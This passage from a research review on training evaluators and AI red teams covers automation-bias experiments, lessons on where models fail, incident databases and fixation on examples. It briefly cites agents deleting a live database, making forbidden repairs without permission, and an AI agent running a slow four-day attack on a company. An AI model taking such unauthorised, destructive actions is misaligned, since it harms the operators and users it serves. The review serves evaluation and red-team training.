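Nearly all of the benefit also comes from the students who worked for only half an hour. Among them, six who had not encountered an earlier failure made the error, compared with none who had. Among those who worked for two hours, the numbers were three and two. The effect may have faded, or the smaller difference may be due to chance, since five errors are too few to tell.

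Manzey and colleagues found some evidence that the effect lasted. Over the two hours, students who had met an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not shrink significantly. The extra checking did not take measurably longer. These students' stated trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure, then slowly recovered. A trainer who asked them how much they trusted the aid might have concluded that the lesson had worn off, although they were still checking as carefully as before. It therefore seems better to record what trainees check than to ask how much they trust the system.

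*Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reported on the same 88 students. The two papers describe one experiment, though they can be mistaken for separate studies.

The simulation also gave students immediate feedback, which evaluators usually lack. If a student ordered the wrong repair, the warning light stayed red and the student had to keep running the damaged subsystem by hand until the right repair was complete. It is unknown whether a trainer's correction works as well as this feedback.

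### Looking without noticing

Manzey and colleagues found that failing to check bad advice only partly explains why people follow it.

Their first experiment had 56 students. Fourteen worked without an aid, and the other 42 had one of three aids, which differed in how much of the repair they took over. When the aid gave its first false diagnosis, 18 of the 42 (43%) followed it. The share ranged from 36% to 50% across the three types of aid, with no significant difference between them. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault wasn't especially hard and the wrong advice probably caused most of the errors. When the aids worked correctly, students who used them got almost every diagnosis right, compared with about 91% for those without.

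Of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The successful students spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, whereas the students who followed the advice spent no longer than usual.

In the second experiment, the experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final false diagnosis, and asked what the student had just seen. Eleven students had accepted it:

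- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of these remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, although the flow had been much lower.
- One had seen and remembered the contradiction but accepted the diagnosis anyway, and could not clearly explain why.

Manzey and colleagues call the second pattern "looking but not seeing". Four people are not many, but the first experiment supports the same conclusion. A record of which steps an evaluator opened is therefore weak evidence that they checked the case. An exercise could instead ask trainees to write down what the trace contains at the important step before they see the automatic judge's verdict. With the deleted database, for example, they would write down what the user had permitted. No one seems to have tested whether this prevents the error, but it would at least show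 the trainer which trainees had opened the step without reading it.

Students in the first experiment also completed fewer of the necessary checks when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6% when a fault needed only two readings, but 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible faults apart. Those with the most automated aid were especially likely to skip these interventions. Similarly, an evaluator may read an agent's code but not run it. Exercises should therefore include some failures that only the more laborious check can reveal.

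### Can training prevent automation bias?

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This seems to conflict with the experiments, which Manzey also worked on.

The experiments strongly support the review's claim about instructions, since every student was warned and many still followed the aid when it was wrong. Whether they support the claim about training depends on what "prevented" means. Live failures made errors less common but didn't eliminate them. Of 11 students, 2 still overlooked the first missed alarm, and of 44 students, 2 still followed a second false diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues cite the review in support of their recommendation to consider live failures for training, so they evidently see no contradiction.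 The review is right if "prevented" means that an operator never wrongly defers to an aid, but it isn't evidence that training is useless.

The review also finds that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. The students always had two side tasks. Whatever their training, evaluators may do better than the students when they read one transcript without interruptions, and worse when they have a hundred to read by evening.

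It is hard to guess how much evaluators would benefit. Even the baseline varied widely between these experiments. Among students who had not encountered a false diagnosis before, 74% followed one in the experiment with missed alarms, 43% in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, and 20% in the second. Differences in preparation may explain some of this variation; for instance, Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a 45-minute practical test.

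Nor did the experimenters measure how often students rejected correct advice after meeting a failure. In the terms used for evaluators, they measured the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate. The students probably didn't become suspicious of everything, because those who met missed alarms in training checked diagnoses no more thoroughly than those who had only received a warning. But they may have become too suspicious of the one function that had failed them. (A later section explains how to separate better detection from greater suspicion.)

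Most of this evidence comes from engineering students in one laboratory using versions of one simulation, and the experiments could only detect effects that appeared within hours. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real workplaces such effects develop over months and years. Failures in real workplaces are also usually much rarer than the two in ten that students saw in training, so operators have more time to forget between them.

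No experiment with current AI assistants seems to have repeated the full design, with live failures in training and a later test on both kinds of error. The results might well differ from those of the simulation, where the readings always clearly contradicted a false diagnosis and the aid gave no reasons for its advice. A language model that wrongly passes a transcript can add a plausible explanation, and the transcript itself may be ambiguous. These differences would probably make commission errors more common and could make a single live failure less instructive, because the trainee may not be convinced the model was wrong.

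## Teaching people where AI models fail

The engineering students learned about an aid's failures by experiencing them. Machine-learning researchers have instead identified where a model tends to fail, taught this to people, and tested whether those people then rely on the model more sensibly. Most participants were paid online workers who used a model's answers for a task of their own, so these studies don't directly test professional evaluators.

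The studies also measure different outcomes. Joint accuracy is the share of final answers a person gets right with a model's help. Anticipation is how well a person predicts whether the model will get a case right. Training can improve one without the other.

### Working out the failures from examples

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) had online workers answer questions about Wikipedia passages with help from a simulated AI. They grouped the questions into 11 topics, such as soccer and music, and made the AI always right on some topics and always wrong on others, so they knew exactly what a worker should learn.

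Workers in the taught group went through nine examples. They answered each question, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. Next they saw two contrasting examples and a list of typical words, meant to show where the topic began and ended. Finally, they wrote a rule about when to trust the AI, and could reread their rules during the test. The test had 15 questions, and the AI's answers to 8 of them were wrong. For each question, workers either answered themselves or pressed a button to submit the AI's answer without seeing it.

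Of the 50 taught workers, 25 wrote correct rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. In a second taught group, which saw highlighted words but no contrasting examples, 14 of 50 wrote correct rules (p = 0.02). The contrasting examples may have helped, but the two groups also studied different questions and solved different shares of them.

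A third group of 50 had no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Taught | Not taught, saw the AI's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 58.2 ± 3.4 | 57.6 ± 3.4 |
| Questions that workers answered themselves | 67.6 ± 4.7 | 57.6 ± 4.7 |
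| Questions that workers left to the AI | 50.7 ± 4.7 | 57.8 ± 4.9 |

Overall, the taught workers did no better, although the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. The last row matters most for evaluators, because leaving a question to the AI is much like approving its output. Workers who left questions to the AI at random would have scored about 47 on them, the AI's own score in the test, while workers who did so only on topics it handled well would have scored close to 100. Even the 25 workers with correct rules scored only 53.4 ± 6.7, which isn't clearly better than chance.

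The rules were on the screen, so the workers can't have forgotten them. They may have struggled to match new questions to the topics, or used the AI whenever a question looked hard. Mozannar and colleagues note that workers often didn't follow their own recommendations.

Across all questions, workers with correct rules scored higher than the other taught workers, at 62.8 compared with 53.5 (p = 0.01). This doesn't show that the correct rules caused the difference, because a careful worker would probably both write a better rule and answer more questions correctly.

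### Supplying the descriptions

Half of the workers had drawn the wrong lessons, so in their 2023 study Mozannar and colleagues used an algorithm, IntegrAI, to find the situations and describe them for participants. They also switched to real models.

In the first task, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred road photos with the help of an object-detection model. In each lesson, they judged a photo and learned whether they and the model had been right. They then read a description of similar photos, saw how well people and the model did on them, and received advice to use or ignore the model. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong. Each group had 50 people, who judged 20 photos each:

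| Group | Accuracy (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Model's help, no lessons | 77.2% ± 1.4 |
| Model's help, lessons with descriptions | 82.6% ± 1.3 |
| Model's help, lessons with examples and feedback only | 80.4% ± 1.4 |

The lessons with descriptions raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (5.2% in the paper's introduction), and the difference is significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.042). The 95% interval, calculated from the standard errors, is roughly 2 to 9 points.

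Everyone, including the comparison group, had first read a short summary of the model's accuracy on several kinds of photo, such as 62% for photos with one to four traffic lights. The gain is more impressive because it was in addition to any benefit from reading that summary.

It is less clear that the descriptions produced the gain. Mozannar and colleagues note that the lessons without descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy, and suggest that IntegrAI's regions gave participants useful insights. But the groups taught with and without descriptions differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so practice and feedback might explain most of the improvement. The lessons without descriptions also used regions from a different algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the descriptions.

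Participants who had the full lessons also pressed the button to use the model's answer for more of the photos (25.5% compared with 16.5%). The difference is borderline, but it suggests that learning where a model fails doesn't necessarily discourage people from using it.

In the second task, participants answered 15 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the exam for language models, with help from GPT-3.5-turbo. Accuracy was 74.4% among those who took seven lessons and 75.0% among those who took none, again with 50 people in each group. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +4 points, so the lessons could have modestly helped or hurt.

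Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons. People alone got 52.8% of the questions right and the model got 72.9%, so people had little to add. The model also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and some of these already expressed doubt, for example because it was unclear which president a question referred to. The comparison group could use these warnings without any lessons.

GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, so the subjects it was weak in are now only of historical interest. The trouble people had benefiting from the lessons may be less specific to that model.

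### Why a correct warning may not lead to a correct answer

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions and gets 70 right. A trained person rejects 24 of the 30 wrong answers and 7 of the 70 right ones. That is a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which would be very good for an evaluator. But the person doesn't know the subject and replaces each rejected answer with one of the other three options at random. About 8 of the 24 rejected wrong answers become right, and all 7 rejected right answers become wrong, so joint accuracy rises only from 70% to about 71%.

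If the questions had been yes-or-no, the person could have reversed each rejected answer. That would have corrected all 24 wrong answers and raised joint accuracy to 87%. This may partly explain why the lessons helped with traffic lights, which are either present or absent, but not with MMLU.

The assumption that people can correct only a third of the errors is realistic. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared more than 420 online participants with GPT-5-mini, a much newer model, on questions from eight benchmarks. The model was wrong on 31.1% of the test questions, and people had the right answer to about 29% of those (8.9% of all test questions).

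Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed participants its two most likely answers, each with an explanation. This raised participants' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's suggestions were right, but by only 5.3 points when they were wrong, which was not statistically significant. These results show that joint accuracy can improve mostly because people accept correct suggestions, with little improvement in catching errors. Participants had not been taught where the model tended to fail, so the experiment doesn't show whether such teaching would have helped.

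Lack of knowledge isn't the only obstacle, though. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people about an AI's failures while they were making decisions, instead of teaching them beforehand. They had 225 online workers spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the same answers with notes about the AI's weaknesses.

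The AI was a mock-up with planned errors. It got 19 of 20 ordinary cases right, but only 2 of 5 in one difficult group and 1 of 5 in another. On the difficult cases, workers in the third condition saw a note such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

Workers who had the AI and the notes scored higher than those without any AI, by about 14 points on reviews (95% interval 6 to 22) and about 8 points on birds (0 to 16). They did no better on satellite images, which people classified well on their own. To isolate the effect of the notes, we need to compare them with workers who saw the AI's answers without notes. That difference in overall accuracy was not significant in any of the three tasks, but with 25 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

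The notes clearly helped with one difficult group, two similar kinds of woodpecker. Workers could tell the birds apart on their own but did worse when they saw the AI's answers, which were mostly wrong. They did well again when a note warned them about the AI. In this case, they only needed a reason to trust their own judgment.

With the fake reviews, the notes made no significant difference to the difficult cases. Cabrera and colleagues think workers may have known that the AI was probably wrong without knowing whether to override it. But because a review is either genuine or fake, a worker who simply reversed the AI's verdict on the reviews with the "20% accurate" note would have been right four times out of five. People seem reluctant to overrule a model on the strength of a statistic alone when they can't see the mistake themselves.

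Practice might help with this. In an exploratory analysis, workers who saw the notes improved by about 0.6 percentage points with each review they judged, while the AI-only group showed no significant improvement. At the start, the notes seem to have made little difference.

### Asking people to predict the failure

Stringham and colleagues suspected that joint accuracy had hidden what people learned from the MMLU lessons. They repeated the study with questions and descriptions from the 2023 experiment, but participants no longer had to answer the questions. They only had to say whether they would use the AI for each one, would not use it, or were uncertain.

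The sample was small and unusual. A pilot with six online workers had produced nonsensical reasons and misunderstandings, so the researchers recruited 20 people from their own network, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends. Each person judged 20 questions, took the lessons and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 people improved (p = 0.0009), and the effect was large (d = 0.88).

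The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of seeing the questions twice. People who know the researchers may also try harder in the second round.

The scoring is a bigger problem. Five of the 20 questions seem to have matched none of the lessons, and the expected answer to them was apparently "uncertain". Participants' accuracy on these questions rose from 0% to 63%, but before the lessons they couldn't have known which questions the lessons wouldn't cover. If these questions made up a quarter of the test, this change alone would have raised the average score by about 16 points. The total gain was 20 points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points for those with it. So most of the improvement may have come from participants learning when to answer "uncertain" rather than getting better at predicting the model's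 failures.

The results by subject show both what people learned and how the lessons misled them:

| Subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

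The lessons mentioned almost every subject in which participants improved, and none of the four in which they got worse. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied some lessons too widely. For example, in one lesson, participants learned that the model did well on questions related to sociology. They may have assumed that this included moral scenarios, for which they predicted failure 16 times before the lessons and 3 times afterwards. An evaluator who made this mistake would miss more of the model's failures.

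Participants made the opposite error in statistics and machine learning. After being taught that the model was likely to fail on questions involving mathematics and calculation, they expected it to fail more often in both subjects. An evaluator who made this error would raise more false alarms. Each of these subjects had at most a few dozen answers, so the exact percentages are unreliable, and the smaller drop in anatomy may just be chance.

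A trainer could guard against both errors by including cases from just outside each pattern, such as a moral scenario in the lesson about sociology. Some workers in the 2021 study still wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow after seeing contrasting examples, so one pair probably isn't enough.

Anticipating a model's failures is closer to an evaluator's work than improving joint accuracy is. An evaluator who reports that a chatbot gave a patient the wrong dose has done something useful even if a pharmacist has to supply the right one, but joint accuracy doesn't measure this. Joint accuracy can also improve because people accept more of a model's correct answers, which doesn't help an evaluator find failures.

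The participants decided whether to ask the model for an answer, whereas an evaluator has to judge an answer the model has already given. Suppose the model gets 40% of the questions in a subject wrong. If an evaluator who knows this flags every answer in the subject, 60% of the flags will be wrong. Knowing the pattern helps the evaluator decide which answers to check, but checking them may require the same expertise as answering the questions. An evaluator who knows the pattern but lacks legal expertise may therefore still miss a subtle error in a legal brief.

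### Learning a pattern or growing wary

People who have seen a model fail may trust it less on every subject instead of learning where it fails. Suppose an evaluator flags 30% of a model's answers in every subject, then takes a lesson about its failures in sociology. If the evaluator then flags 60% of sociology answers and still 30% of the rest, they have learned the pattern. If they flag 60% of all answers, the lesson has only made them more wary. A test with only sociology questions would give the same result in both cases.

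*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how people react when a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions fails. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and studied 577 US adults, each of whom watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

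Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and win $0.50 if it drew them correctly. The computer picked a random price for each diagram, and participants who bid at least that much paid the random price instead of their bid. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five, and both drops were significant (p = 0.009 and p = 0.028). The kind of failure mattered much less. People bid 23 cents on average after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.161). Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to lower bids more.

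So the number of failures made people warier in general. They may also have learned something about the pattern. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on complex diagrams should have bid less for those and more for simple ones, and these changes could cancel out in the average over all the new diagrams. The paper reports no direct test of this, but one of its proposals for further work is to vary how easy the pattern is to learn.

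The participants' wariness also didn't closely track the failure rate. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen and cared only about average winnings would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Actual bids started far lower and fell by 6 cents instead of 20. Some of the gap is reasonable, because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted that they could. Still, showing people more failures may not make their trust more accurate.

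General warnings seem even less useful. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review experiments in which AI systems gave people plausible but false information. They distinguish suspecting that an answer is wrong from checking it and from relying on it. In one experiment, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much they followed its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

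Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in information about where a model tends to fail, though they call the evidence limited. The evidence may be weaker than their review suggests. They cite the experiment with reviews, satellite images and birds as showing better error-checking across three domains, but Cabrera and colleagues found a significant benefit of the notes in only one of the six difficult groups, the woodpeckers.

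Courses in AI literacy are broader than lessons about one model's failure patterns, and their results also vary with the outcome measured. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that such a course improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. In a 2025 preprint that it cites, a short course did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. Both results could hold if students become more careful about how they use a model but still can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

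## Training red teams with past incidents

Knowing where a model tends to fail is less useful to a red team than to an evaluator, because a red team also has to find failures that nobody has recorded. Past incidents may widen its search by showing testers kinds of failure they would not have imagined, or narrow it if testers spend their time reproducing what they have just read. Researchers have shown incidents to students and to people who build AI applications, but nobody seems to have run the most direct experiment, which is to have half of a group of red teamers study past incidents and then compare what each half finds.

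### Incidents in the classroom

*The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) describes an 80-minute activity in a graduate course on AI and society. Each student read summaries of ten incidents, picked one, and noted who was responsible, who was harmed and how the case ended. Teams of four then looked for a recent incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it. Of the 36 students who took part, 30 completed questionnaires both before and after the class. The study had no control group.

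Two-thirds of the students (66.7%) said that the activity had made them more motivated to take the course, and nobody reported less motivation. Both questionnaires also asked which value was most urgent to address in AI:

| Most urgent value | Students before | Students after |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 12 |
| Fairness | 9 | 6 |
| Transparency | 6 | 3 |
| Accountability and governance | 3 | 6 |
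| Privacy | 3 | 2 |
| Performance and efficiency | 0 | 1 |

The priorities moved towards safety and accountability, but two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.22 and 0.34, so the shift could easily be chance. Feffer and colleagues consider these values fairly close to the usual threshold of 0.05, which seems generous. They also warn against generalising from so few students. Two of the three researchers taught the course, and they acknowledge that students may have felt obliged to support the project.

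The study measured students' attitudes toward safety but not their ability to notice unsafe systems, and seeing safety as urgent may not improve that ability. Nobody in the class had to make a system fail. The search for unrecorded incidents was most like a red team's work, because students had to look beyond the examples they were given, but they were still looking for failures that somebody else had already found.

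Feffer and colleagues think that the database may have pushed students towards safety because it contains so many incidents such as crashes of self-driving cars. If so, the students were partly absorbing the database's mix of cases, which depends on what journalists and editors choose to record. A red team that browsed the same entries might look for dramatic physical accidents even if its product is a chatbot for tax questions.

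### Incidents for people who build AI applications

Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) is a tool that shows people past incidents while they write the instructions for an AI application. It compares those instructions with more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database and lists up to 30 that are close in meaning. A language model also suggests ways people might use the application and a harm that could follow from each. Users can extend these suggestions into a tree of uses, affected people and harms in the full version, but not in the simpler Farsight Lite.

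Wang and colleagues tested both versions with 42 people at Google, mostly software engineers and product managers. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms that an email summariser might cause, without any aid. They then used Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide to think about a program that detects toxic text. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without any aid. Fourteen people used each aid in the middle step:

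| Aid in the middle step | Average change in harms named without an aid |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

Both increases are statistically significant, but Wang and colleagues only tested each change against zero, not whether the groups differed from one another. The gap is fairly large, but part of it may come from three people in the guide group who named fewer harms at the end, perhaps because the guide had tired them. Wang and colleagues also write that the full version did better than Farsight Lite on every measure, although Lite had the larger gain on this one.

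It's hard to tell whether the extra harms participants suggested were useful. Seven raters with experience in responsible AI scored how likely and how severe each harm was, and the averages did not change significantly in any group. But the raters barely agreed with one another, with kappas of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, so the scores could have missed a real change in quality. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the likelihood of this as 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale.

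The incidents may also have contributed little to the gain. Farsight and Farsight Lite both combine incidents with a language model's suggestions, and the study had no version with incidents alone. Participants rated the list of incidents lower than the other features. Some found the articles irrelevant, for example when the list for a maths tutor program included general stories about chatbots inventing facts. A relevant article about bias in sentiment analysis, which judges the mood of a text, led some participants to consider bias in the program that detects toxic text, but others missed the connection.

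There is some evidence that participants searched more widely after using an aid. Before using it, most began with technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more began by asking who would use the product and for what. Those who used the full version of the aid were especially likely to consider people who never use the product, and harms that lead to further harms. Wang and colleagues think unexpected suggestions from the language model prompted this.

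However, some participants also adopted Farsight's categories, saying that they now sorted uses into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses. This helps someone who had never thought about misuse, but it could also make them miss a failure that doesn't fit any of the three. Wang and colleagues ask whether such aids might lead people to overlook other kinds of harm.

People took the unaided test immediately after using the tool, so the effect may not last. Red teams also have to do more than name a harm. A tester who writes "the agent might delete a customer's files" still has to find the circumstances in which the agent does this.

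### Newer aids and what they measure

Several later tools use the same idea. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes RiskRAG, which helps developers anticipate a model's risks by drawing on the AI Incident Database and the documentation of other models.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a program that estimates which past incidents are relevant to a new product. It draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, another public collection. When a user describes a product, a language model labels it on eight features, such as its technology, field of application and intended users. The program scores each incident by combining a learned weight for each feature the incident shares with the product and a weight for the similarity of the two descriptions. It then shows the five highest-scoring incidents.

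A language model compared RiskLens's recommendations with those of a generic method and preferred RiskLens's in 86.2% of cases. After trying the tool, 21 people familiar with AI suggested further criteria, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. Tang and colleagues turned these into 13 more features, and the preference rose to 91.4%. But they also gave the judging model revised criteria from the same people, so the change in the test may explain part of the increase. A language model also supplied the relevance ratings that RiskLens learned from, so both percentages measure how well the ranking agrees with a language model's relevance ratings.

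The evidence about the 21 users is more limited. Tang and colleagues conclude from the users' diagrams and explanations of their reasoning that the users considered a broader range of risks and relied more on incidents to justify their judgments. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the users would find more failures.

A red team might also want a different ranking. Tang and colleagues point out that an incident from another field can reveal a cause that matters to the new product. A program that ranks incidents by shared features will tend to put such incidents below cases the testers could probably have imagined themselves. It might help to take three incidents from the top of the list and two from unrelated fields that share only a suspected cause with the product.

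### Fixation on examples

Design researchers have found that seeing an example can limit the ideas people come up with. In *Design Fixation* (1991), Jansson and Smith gave people engineering problems, such as designing a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed some of them an example solution first. Those who saw the example used more of its features in their own designs, including ones that made it a poor solution. *Fixation or Inspiration?* (2015), a meta-analysis by Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, found that examples can inspire designers as well as constrain them, depending partly on which examples they see.

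Red teamers may be even more tempted to copy recorded failures, because each one is an attack or a set of circumstances that worked. Suppose a team reads about the Replit deletion and then tests an office assistant with access to email, calendars and payments. The team might spend the day trying to make the assistant delete things and miss that it would send a confidential attachment to everyone in a meeting, because nobody thought to test that.

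Copying can still be useful to a red team, which has to check for known failures as well as search for unknown ones, whereas the designers in these experiments were trying to produce something new. If the assistant does delete a calendar without permission, the operator needs to know, and a test that closely copies an old failure is often the quickest way to find out.

In the experiment with stories of failed and successful managers, students came up with as many ideas of their own after stories of failure as after stories of success. This is only limited reassurance, because every student was given stories, so the experiment can't show how many ideas they would have had without them.

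Counting failures won't reveal fixation. A team that finds 10 failures with six causes before a course, and 14 failures with three causes after it, has found more failures but searched more narrowly. Farsight's main result is this kind of count, so the observations about how participants thought are better evidence of a wider search than the two or three extra harms.

### What organisations teach

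For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it, and more than half had less than a year's experience. In reviewing earlier research, they note that some companies supplement manual testing with databases of examples or with prompt templates, which are partly written requests that a tester completes. They also cite a study by Dominique and colleagues in which templates improved the performance of non-experts. This suggests that ready-made material can help beginners, though they may mostly find the kinds of failure that the templates cover.

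Microsoft's AI Red Team teaches a course at Black Hat, a series of security conferences. According to Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice*, the course covers weaknesses in ordinary software, weaknesses specific to AI, and the kinds of harm that responsible-AI teams study. The instructors draw on their own assessments of high-risk AI systems, so students presumably hear about failures that never reached a public database. By the end, students should be able to test a system for the ten vulnerabilities on a widely used list from OWASP, a software security organisation. That is a reasonable standard for a beginner, but all ten are known categories. Black Hat gives no results for people who have taken the course.

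In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe two ways OpenAI instructs outside testers. Testers looking for new risks often get open-ended instructions. In more structured work, OpenAI specifies the areas to test and the kinds of attacker to imagine. Its staff usually choose the initial areas, based partly on problems they already know about, and the outside experts can then add others. Past failures therefore influence where testing begins, even for testers who never read an incident report.

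OpenAI also turns red-team findings into tests that it can repeat. For the image generator DALL-E 3, this worked roughly as follows:

1. Outside testers explored the system freely and found gaps in areas such as misleading images and images of self-harm.
2. OpenAI selected some of these areas and used the testers' requests as a starting set.
3. GPT-4 wrote many more requests of the same kinds.
4. A classifier checked whether the language model that passed requests to DALL-E 3 refused the forbidden ones or rewrote them acceptably.

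In another case, testers noticed that GPT-4o's voice mode sometimes imitated the user's voice. OpenAI then built a test that detects when the model departs from its assigned voice. Ahmad and colleagues list this imitation among the new risks that red teaming has uncovered. A tester who only replayed older failures of text chatbots would be unlikely to have found it.

This arrangement seems sensible, because a computer can check old failures after every update while people look for new ones. But when a model writes new requests by imitating old ones, they will mostly stay within the old categories. A system that passes may still fail in other ways. An agent can, for example, resist every hidden instruction in a benchmark and still delete a database unprompted. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that findings can go out of date as a system changes. They describe OpenAI's practice and don't test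 whether red teamers who know earlier findings discover more.

At least one security training organisation, SANS, has built material around an attack by an AI agent that apparently happened in 2026. According to *SEC536*, its page for a course on testing AI systems, the agent attacked a company for four days. The company's security software raised alerts, but none ranked high enough for anyone to act on. SANS turned the defenders' account of their mistakes into nine questions for other teams. The questions include whether a team's rules would wake somebody during a slow attack in which no single event looks critical, and whether the team has examined the AI model it would rely on in an emergency for hidden behaviour.

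The questions are for defenders, but a red team could also use them to test whether its own organisation would notice such an attack. SANS does not name the company and offers no evidence that teams do better after answering the questions. It also uses the answers to direct people to its own courses. Nine questions from one incident could themselves cause fixation on that kind of attack, when the next agent might be fast and conspicuous.

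Red-team training also carries risks. Some of Farsight's users reported discomfort or anxiety after thinking about so many possible harms, and red teamers often have to read worse material. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, as well as tight control over findings that could help an attacker. A trainer can usually teach the cause of a failure without sharing the exact input that triggered it.

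### Keeping the search wide

No one seems to have tested how to prevent fixation in AI red teams, so the following methods are inferences from the research on examples and from the studies above.

A trainer can show several cases that share a cause but little else. In the cases of the deleted database and the cancelled hotel bookings, the user asked about a problem and the agent made a forbidden repair. In a third case, a building manager could ask why one office is cold, and the agent could restart the boiler during a maintenance lock. Testers who have seen only the first case may conclude that they should look for deletions. With all three, they are more likely to notice that the agent treated a question as permission to act, and they can then look for the same failure in a fourth setting in the sandbox.

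The cases should also come from outside the team's speciality. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional security red teams. All the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the security papers did. The AI papers left out several stages of a conventional security test, such as scanning a system for weaknesses. A course that uses cases from only one of these fields would probably leave trainees with the same gaps.

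Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming began as a way to challenge an organisation's assumptions, and that AI red teams have narrowed it to a search for flaws in models. In the Replit case, they would presumably want testers to ask why the agent could change live data without approval, as well as how to make it disobey. A lawyer or a customer-support worker may notice such a gap more readily than another engineer.

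Testers should work alone before they see any cases. Each person could spend an hour listing ways the system might fail and trying the most promising ones. The team then combines the lists, studies the cases and searches again. This preserves ideas that testers might not have had after reading the cases, and it lets the trainer see what the cases changed. If the team had 25 distinct ideas beforehand, and 12 of the 15 it adds afterwards involve deleting something, the cases have probably influenced it too strongly. People can also become attached to their own first ideas, so swapping lists before the second search may help.

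Scoring should reward teams for finding failures outside the known categories. Suppose team A makes an agent delete data without permission in 12 different ways, all with the same known cause, while team B finds five failures with four causes, two of which are new to the operator. A simple count favours team A. If the trainer instead gives one point for each known cause and two for each new one, team A gets 1 point and team B gets 6.

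This rule needs safeguards, because a team could score points for trivial failures. A reviewer should first confirm that the failure could harm someone and that its cause is new, since an old cause can look new in an unfamiliar setting. The operator should also receive team A's full list, whatever its score, because twelve ways to cause the same deletion suggest that blocking one of them won't solve the problem.

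## Training models to detect failures

Many evaluators are now language models, since people can't read every transcript that an operator's agents produce. A trainer can give these models recorded failures as examples in the prompt, as a library to search, or as training data.

### Examples, retrieval and training

Putting examples in the prompt takes the least work. The trainer gives the model its instructions, a few recorded failures and contrast cases with the right verdict and reason for each, and then the new transcript. The trainer adjusts the choice, wording and order of the examples, not the model, until the verdicts improve on other labelled cases. For the support agent that wrongly refused a refund, one example could show it answering without the order record, and another could show it retrying the database and answering correctly. With so few cases, a model may pick up the wrong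 feature and flag every conversation in which a database returns an error. Long transcripts also leave room for only a few examples.

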